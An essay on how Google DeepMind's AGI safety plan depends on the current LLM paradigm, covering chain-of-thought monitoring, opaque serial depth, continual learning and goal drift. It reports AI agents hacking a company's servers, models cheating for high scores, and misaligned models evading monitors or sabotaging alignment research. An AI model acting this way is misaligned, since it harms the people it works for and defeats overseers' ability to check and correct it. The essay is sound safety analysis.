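| Interpretability | Tools that fit the network, and internals that stay the same | Matters more | Needs repeating | Needs new tools | People read the program instead |
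| Access control | A developer who controls the system's computers and tools | Works | Works, with regular reviews | Works only where developers install it | Works |
| Capability evaluations | A finished system, and time to test it | Mostly work | Results go out of date | May come too late | Work |
| Protection of model weights | Weights that are expensive to reproduce, and few developers | Works | Works, with more copies to protect | Fails | Must protect the program instead |
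| Safety cases | Evidence that still fits the system | Weaker | Expire | Need rebuilding | Need rebuilding, but may be easier |

Most of the safeguards would work just as well on a network trained without gradient descent, although some versions of robust training and some interpretability tools use gradients. The plan depends much more on whether training ends, whether people can follow what the system is doing, and how many groups can build it.

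Measures that engineers apply from outside the system also carry over to a new paradigm better than training methods that shape its goals, because training methods have to fit the way a system learns. A locked-down computer restricts a transformer and a brain-like AGI in the same way, at least until the system is clever enough to find a flaw in the restrictions.

### If models stop writing out their reasoning

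Information in a transformer moves from early layers to later ones, so the model can bring a result back to an early layer only by writing it as text and reading it again. Long step-by-step reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where a monitor can see it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. Mint's September 2026 opinion piece *Caution* recounts that reading it also helped researchers work out how several of OpenAI's agents had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face that year.

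Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work out how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. They treat a network's calculation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Many operations can happen at the same time, but some have to wait for the results of others. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the circuit. Different circuits can compute the same function, so they take the one with the shortest longest path:

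$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, $C$ is a circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, any function would count as shallow, because a circuit could store every possible answer in a huge table.

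They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a cut-off, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers at once, adds the products in two rounds, and applies a cut-off, which takes 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies four numbers at once and adds the products in two rounds, which takes 3 steps.

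The depth is therefore at most 9. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between two points that people can read, such as one fragment of text and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of Google language models, the limit is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of text fragments. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662 steps, and doubling the text would add only 20. The figure limits how much the model could do unseen and doesn't measure how much it actually does.

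Other designs allow far more. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each fragment to the next without turning it into text. For a network with $L$ layers and $D$ numbers in each set of activations, the depth grows in proportion to

$$L(\log T + \log D) \;\text{ for a transformer} \qquad (L+T)\log D \;\text{ for a recurrent network}$$

In an invented example with 60 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 fragments, the transformer gets $60 \times (17+13) = 1{,}800$ steps and the recurrent network gets about 1.7 million, with base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures" to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

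OpenAI seems to have taken a step in the other direction. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning that information goes through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. With $k$ passes, the transformer's opaque depth rises about $k$-fold. If $k$ is small, this is a much smaller change than switching to a fully recurrent network. According to Mint, OpenAI has limited the technique so that its researchers can still monitor the chain of thought. But the company also said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model.

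Architecture is only one reason a model's reasoning can become less transparent. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI's researchers studied its models from GPT-5 to Astra and found that they could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. The researchers attributed the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods, efforts to save computation and the models' greater ability. In some of their tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, so the loss doesn't prove that the models are hiding anything.

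Written reasoning can also become harder to understand even if the architecture stays the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the reasoning to be readable largely because pretraining teaches models to imitate human text. But reasoning training rewards whatever text helps to solve a problem, whether or not people can follow it. They think reasoning training has had less influence than pretraining so far, but that its influence could grow as developers scale it up.

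If written reasoning disappeared, a monitor could still check what a model did, and debaters could still argue about its answers, but a judge would have less to compare their arguments with. Interpretability would matter more because it would be one of the few remaining ways to see why a model acted. But in 2025, Shah and colleagues considered it too immature for uses such as detecting a misaligned model pretending to be aligned. GPT-6 Astra is still a large language model, so developers could lose one of their best safeguards without a paradigm shift.

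### If models keep learning after release

A safety case is about a particular system at a particular time, which suits a model whose weights never change after testing. The plan describes four kinds of argument against misalignment:

- *Inability:* the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- *Control:* if the system tried, its developers would notice and stop it.
- *Incentives:* training gave the system the intended goal.
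- *Understanding:* researchers know how the system works well enough to rule out harmful outputs without testing every input.

In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought the inability argument might soon stop applying to new models, and that the understanding argument was far from possible. That leaves the control and incentives arguments, and continual learning would weaken both. A control argument relies on tests of what the system can get past its monitors, and the system might learn to get more past them after the tests. An incentives argument relies on the rewards that shaped the system, and the system might be rewarded for something else as it keeps learning.

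The plan includes online training after release as a form of robust training, so developers could keep correcting a model while people used it. To do this, they would need judgements about enough of what the model was learning from. A model that learned from every conversation and task would learn from a great deal that nobody had checked.

Continual learning would also make monitoring harder, because weights that changed in use would be a lasting memory that people couldn't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such a memory makes the opaque serial depth unbounded, since its contents could result from any amount of earlier hidden computation. A monitor could read every word of a model's reasoning today and still miss a conclusion that the model had reached and stored a month ago.

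The developer would also have more systems to test. If a million customers each had a copy that learned separately, there would be a million different models after the first day. The developer could avoid this by collecting experience from all the copies, training one new version on it, and testing that version before release. This would restore the separate training phase that most of the plan relies on, but customers would have to wait for the next version before their assistants learned anything lasting.

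### If many groups can train the system

Protecting weights works only if stealing a model is much easier than making one. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a brain-like AGI once its algorithm is known, so nobody would need to steal one. The algorithm would need protecting instead, and it might already be public. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says progress toward AGI comes from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code.

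Access control and monitoring would still work for groups that used them. The difficulty is getting every group to do so. As an invented example, suppose that each developer has a 99.9% chance of using adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.999^{5} \approx 99.5\% \;\text{ with five developers} \qquad 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.005\% \;\text{ with ten thousand}$$

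Shah and colleagues already say that one company's safeguards accomplish little if a malicious user can switch to a less careful company's model. Governments and the industry might fix this through common standards if there were only five companies, but they would first have to find the developers if there were ten thousand small groups.

Evaluations could fail for a different reason. The plan uses them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which works if the model's abilities grow gradually between tests. If brain-like AGI arose as suddenly as Byrnes expects, an early version could pass an inability test without hiding any abilities, and support a correct safety case that was out of date a few weeks later. Byrnes also expects that nobody, inside or outside the company that built it, would use such a system before it could take control. A developer that tested models only before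 release might therefore never test it.

These conclusions depend on Byrnes's estimates of hardware and speed. If Greenblatt is right that early versions would need huge clusters of chips, only a few companies could build them at first. Protecting the weights and testing the system would then be useful again, though the tests and training methods would still need to fit the new design.

A similar problem could arise without any new learning algorithm. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This would defeat the plan's access restrictions only if people could easily reproduce the components. If such a society needed frontier models, the companies that made them could still control access to it.

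One measure not in the table would help regardless of the number of developers. Under *societal readiness*, Shah and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure. Those fixes would still work against a different kind of AI. But they cover only the flaws people can find and fix, and a system far more capable than the one that made the repairs might find others.

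### If the system hardly learns

Robust training would be pointless for a system that relied on hand-written rules and search, because there would be no training to improve. Goal misgeneralisation would also disappear, because the system would have no learned goal.

Specification gaming would remain a problem, since search exploits a flawed measure just as learning does. Programmers could still use amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge a program's plans, to find such flaws. They would have to correct the code themselves, however.

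The system might be easier to inspect, because people can read rules in a way that they can't read weights, but millions of interacting rules could still surprise them. Formal methods would also become more useful. So although this change would break the assumption most clearly, it might harm safety less than continual learning, which the definition allows.

### The risks that the plan postponed

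Shah and colleagues postpone addressing a risk when they can't yet see how the necessary capability would arise. They argue that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how it would arise, and that smooth progress should give researchers time to respond. The rule is sensible, but it leaves some risks out of the plan only because of how current models work.

Goal drift is the most important of these problems. Suppose developers train a system to protect "the user's files". While working, the system develops a much better theory of how computers store information, in which nothing corresponds exactly to a file. It then has to decide what its goal means, and the developers might not accept its answer. Their training may not help, because it took place before the new theory existed.

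In 2025 the plan gave three reasons to think models were far from this: the difficulty of the ARC-AGI puzzles, the limits of existing architectures on sequential reasoning, and a 2020 prediction by Ajeya Cotra that AI would lag well behind people at learning how to learn.

All three reasons are weaker in late 2026. Models have almost solved the original puzzles and made rapid progress on a much harder version. Transformers get around much of their limit on sequential reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, which reasoning models already did when the plan appeared. If the reports about recurrent depth are correct, Astra can also do more sequential reasoning without writing out the steps.

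None of this proves that goal drift is happening. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle hasn't necessarily changed its basic picture of the world, and may keep nothing it learned when the task ends. But learning during use is the ability that Shah and colleagues wanted developers to watch, so they now need a new reason to postpone work on goal drift or a direct way to deal with it.

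Monitoring could help while models reason in words, because a monitor might see a model reinterpret its instructions. If models could do more sequential reasoning in their activations, without writing it out, that evidence would be lost and drift would become more likely.

Continual learning would also make it less clear what counts as another postponed risk, AI editing its own weights. A system that chose its own tasks and selected its best work for further training would strongly influence how its weights changed, even though it wouldn't edit them directly. Developers could reach this point by gradually giving a model more control over its training data, with no obvious moment to reconsider the postponed risk.

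### Whether aligned AI could carry safety across

If automated researchers replaced human ones, Shah and colleagues would rely on *bootstrapping*, in which aligned AI systems help to align their successors. Bootstrapping might also help if a new paradigm arrived. Even if the old safeguards didn't work on a new kind of AI, aligned LLMs could help people design new ones much faster than people could alone.

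Shah and colleagues say that only the plan's first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. An aligned model would do its best to align the next one. Access control and monitoring are meant to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do good research. A misaligned model could also sabotage the work in ways that are hard to notice, because people can't easily check research into questions nobody has answered before.

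The safeguards that hold up best after a paradigm shift are therefore the least able to help align the new kind of system. A developer could keep an untrustworthy LLM under control until a brain-like AGI appeared and still have only its human staff to design safeguards for the new system.

A simple calculation shows why a change of paradigm could be the weakest link. Suppose that each generation of AI aligns the next with probability $q$. If the steps are independent, the chance that alignment survives $n$ of them is $q^n$. With $q = 0.98$ and ten steps,

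$$0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$$

If one of the ten crosses to a new paradigm and has only a 70% chance of success,

$$0.98^{9} \times 0.70 \approx 58\%$$

These probabilities are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent, because a misaligned model might deliberately misalign all its successors. Still, improving the unfamiliar step would help more than making the nine familiar ones perfect, which would raise the total only to 70%.

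Today's training may not be able to produce the trustworthy first model. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he says nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He is judging current models, and better oversight might change his view before bootstrapping becomes necessary.

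LLMs would also have to become good at alignment research before the new paradigm arrived, and whoever developed the paradigm would have to use that research. This is quite likely if a leading company's own LLMs make the discovery, but less so if an unknown group makes it with a few chips. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at similar rates for now, because both involve tasks such as writing experiments and building datasets. A paradigm shift could upset that balance, because a new learning algorithm would improve capabilities immediately, while much of the corresponding safety research would not have started yet.

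### The time left to replan

Albanie expects the company to revise its plan. He told Filan that writing down the assumptions had helped him think about when the company would need to throw away parts of its approach. Stating them is an advantage, because people can't notice that an assumption has failed if they never knew they were making it.

Revising the plan will take time, and some parts will take longer than others. Engineers could probably put a new kind of AI behind existing access controls within weeks. New training methods would take much longer. Researchers proposed debate, one such method, in 2018, and eight years later they were still correcting its theorems and had only modest experimental support for it. If an equivalent method for a new paradigm also took eight years, and people saw the paradigm coming two years ahead, they would have to start work six years before they saw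 it coming to have the method ready when it arrived.

Automated researchers might shorten that period greatly, and some of the work on debate would carry over to any system that could argue in words. Even so, the comparison is uncomfortable because Byrnes expects at most two years of warning.

Shah and colleagues rely on the current paradigm's head start and on approximate continuity to provide more warning. The head start would give little warning of a new paradigm that needed only a few chips. Nor would continuity help much if a large company suddenly moved a promising method to an entire data centre, because progress can be smooth relative to computing power and still be too fast for the plan to be revised in time.

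The company could prepare more easily if it had decided in advance what would make it replan. The plan includes such triggers for dangerous capabilities. Developers set a threshold, link it to an evaluation score, forecast when a model will reach it, and prepare safeguards by then. Shah and colleagues say they must be ready to revise their approach if the paradigm assumption fails, but they don't specify what would trigger a revision, who would be responsible for it, or what its budget would be.

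Useful triggers are not hard to imagine:

- A frontier model's opaque serial depth rises well above that of an ordinary transformer.
- A company releases a general model whose weights keep changing in use.
- A system that learned without human text matches foundation models on a wide range of tasks.
- A new algorithm reaches the same performance as existing ones with a hundredth of the computation.

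None of these signs would prove that a paradigm shift had begun, but each would show that some of the plan's safeguards needed fresh tests. Someone at the company would need to watch for the signs and have the authority to move researchers onto the problem. The budget could be small at first, because a few people could build toy versions of rival systems and find out which safeguards failed on them.

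Better measurements would help too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether existing AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months. People would know still less about a system with a different design, so a trigger based on how the system works might be more reliable than one based on an estimate of its danger.

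Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Google DeepMind could draw on this work and on agent foundations if it had to replan, but it would still need to adapt the results to a particular system.

### Influencing which designs win

A developer can also try to stick to AI designs that suit its safeguards. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the plan, argue for this in their 2026 essay "The case for reasoning transparency". They describe a model's chain of thought as a window into its reasoning through which people can look for scheming and deception, and say "we must strive to keep that window open". The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, published the essay on its website. The institute presents its essays as their authors'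 ideas, not as Google's official view.

If people can choose between designs, they can partly decide the future of the paradigm as well as forecast it. The 2025 plan already allowed for this in its section on *safer design patterns*, which are choices that make a system easier to keep safe while making it somewhat worse in other ways. One is to have the system explain its reasoning in a form that people approve of. Shah and Dragan's essay applies the same thinking to a feature that the industry might otherwise abandon.

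Other developers have supported the idea. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Its authors include Shah, Dragan and Legg, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies develop and publish evaluations of how well people can monitor their models. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes the measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues more specific, to support a proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

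Commercial incentives often favour less readable designs. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found in earlier research that a fairly small model that wrote out long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, which is a large expense for a company that answers millions of requests.

Changes in training are also making recurrent designs more practical. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, these designs are at a heavy disadvantage in pretraining but not in the later stages. Companies used to use about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 suggested that it had used about the same amount for each. As the later stages take up a larger share of the computation, developers lose less by choosing a recurrent design.

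GPT-6 Astra is an early test of whether shared norms can withstand these incentives. Mark Chen, an OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the 2025 recommendations, yet the company reportedly used recurrent depth in the model a year later. It also reportedly limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable, so concern about monitoring may have influenced the design even though it didn't keep recurrent depth out of a leading model.

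Google DeepMind has a similar conflict, because Hassabis wants the company to develop continual learning and better memory, two of the changes that would most weaken its existing safeguards. The company could look for safer versions, such as memories stored as text that people can read, or updates tested before release. If these performed worse than hidden memory and constant learning, it would have to decide how much capability to give up, knowing that its competitors might not make the same choice.

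Governments could reduce that pressure by making the choice together. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Each country would let the other see all its AI research, including its architectures, and they could agree to ban any architectures that worried them. They could then rule out a dangerous design before it became standard, but this would require far more openness than companies or governments accept today.

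Regulation would be much easier to enforce for giant models than for small experiments. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate researchers who test toy models and publish the results. He adds that many people working to replace LLMs sincerely describe their methods as safer, for example because they are easier to control or interpret, so public campaigns against LLMs may help them. A company such as Google DeepMind can influence what other large companies build, but it has much less influence over the small groups that might produce the kind of AI its safeguards fit worst.
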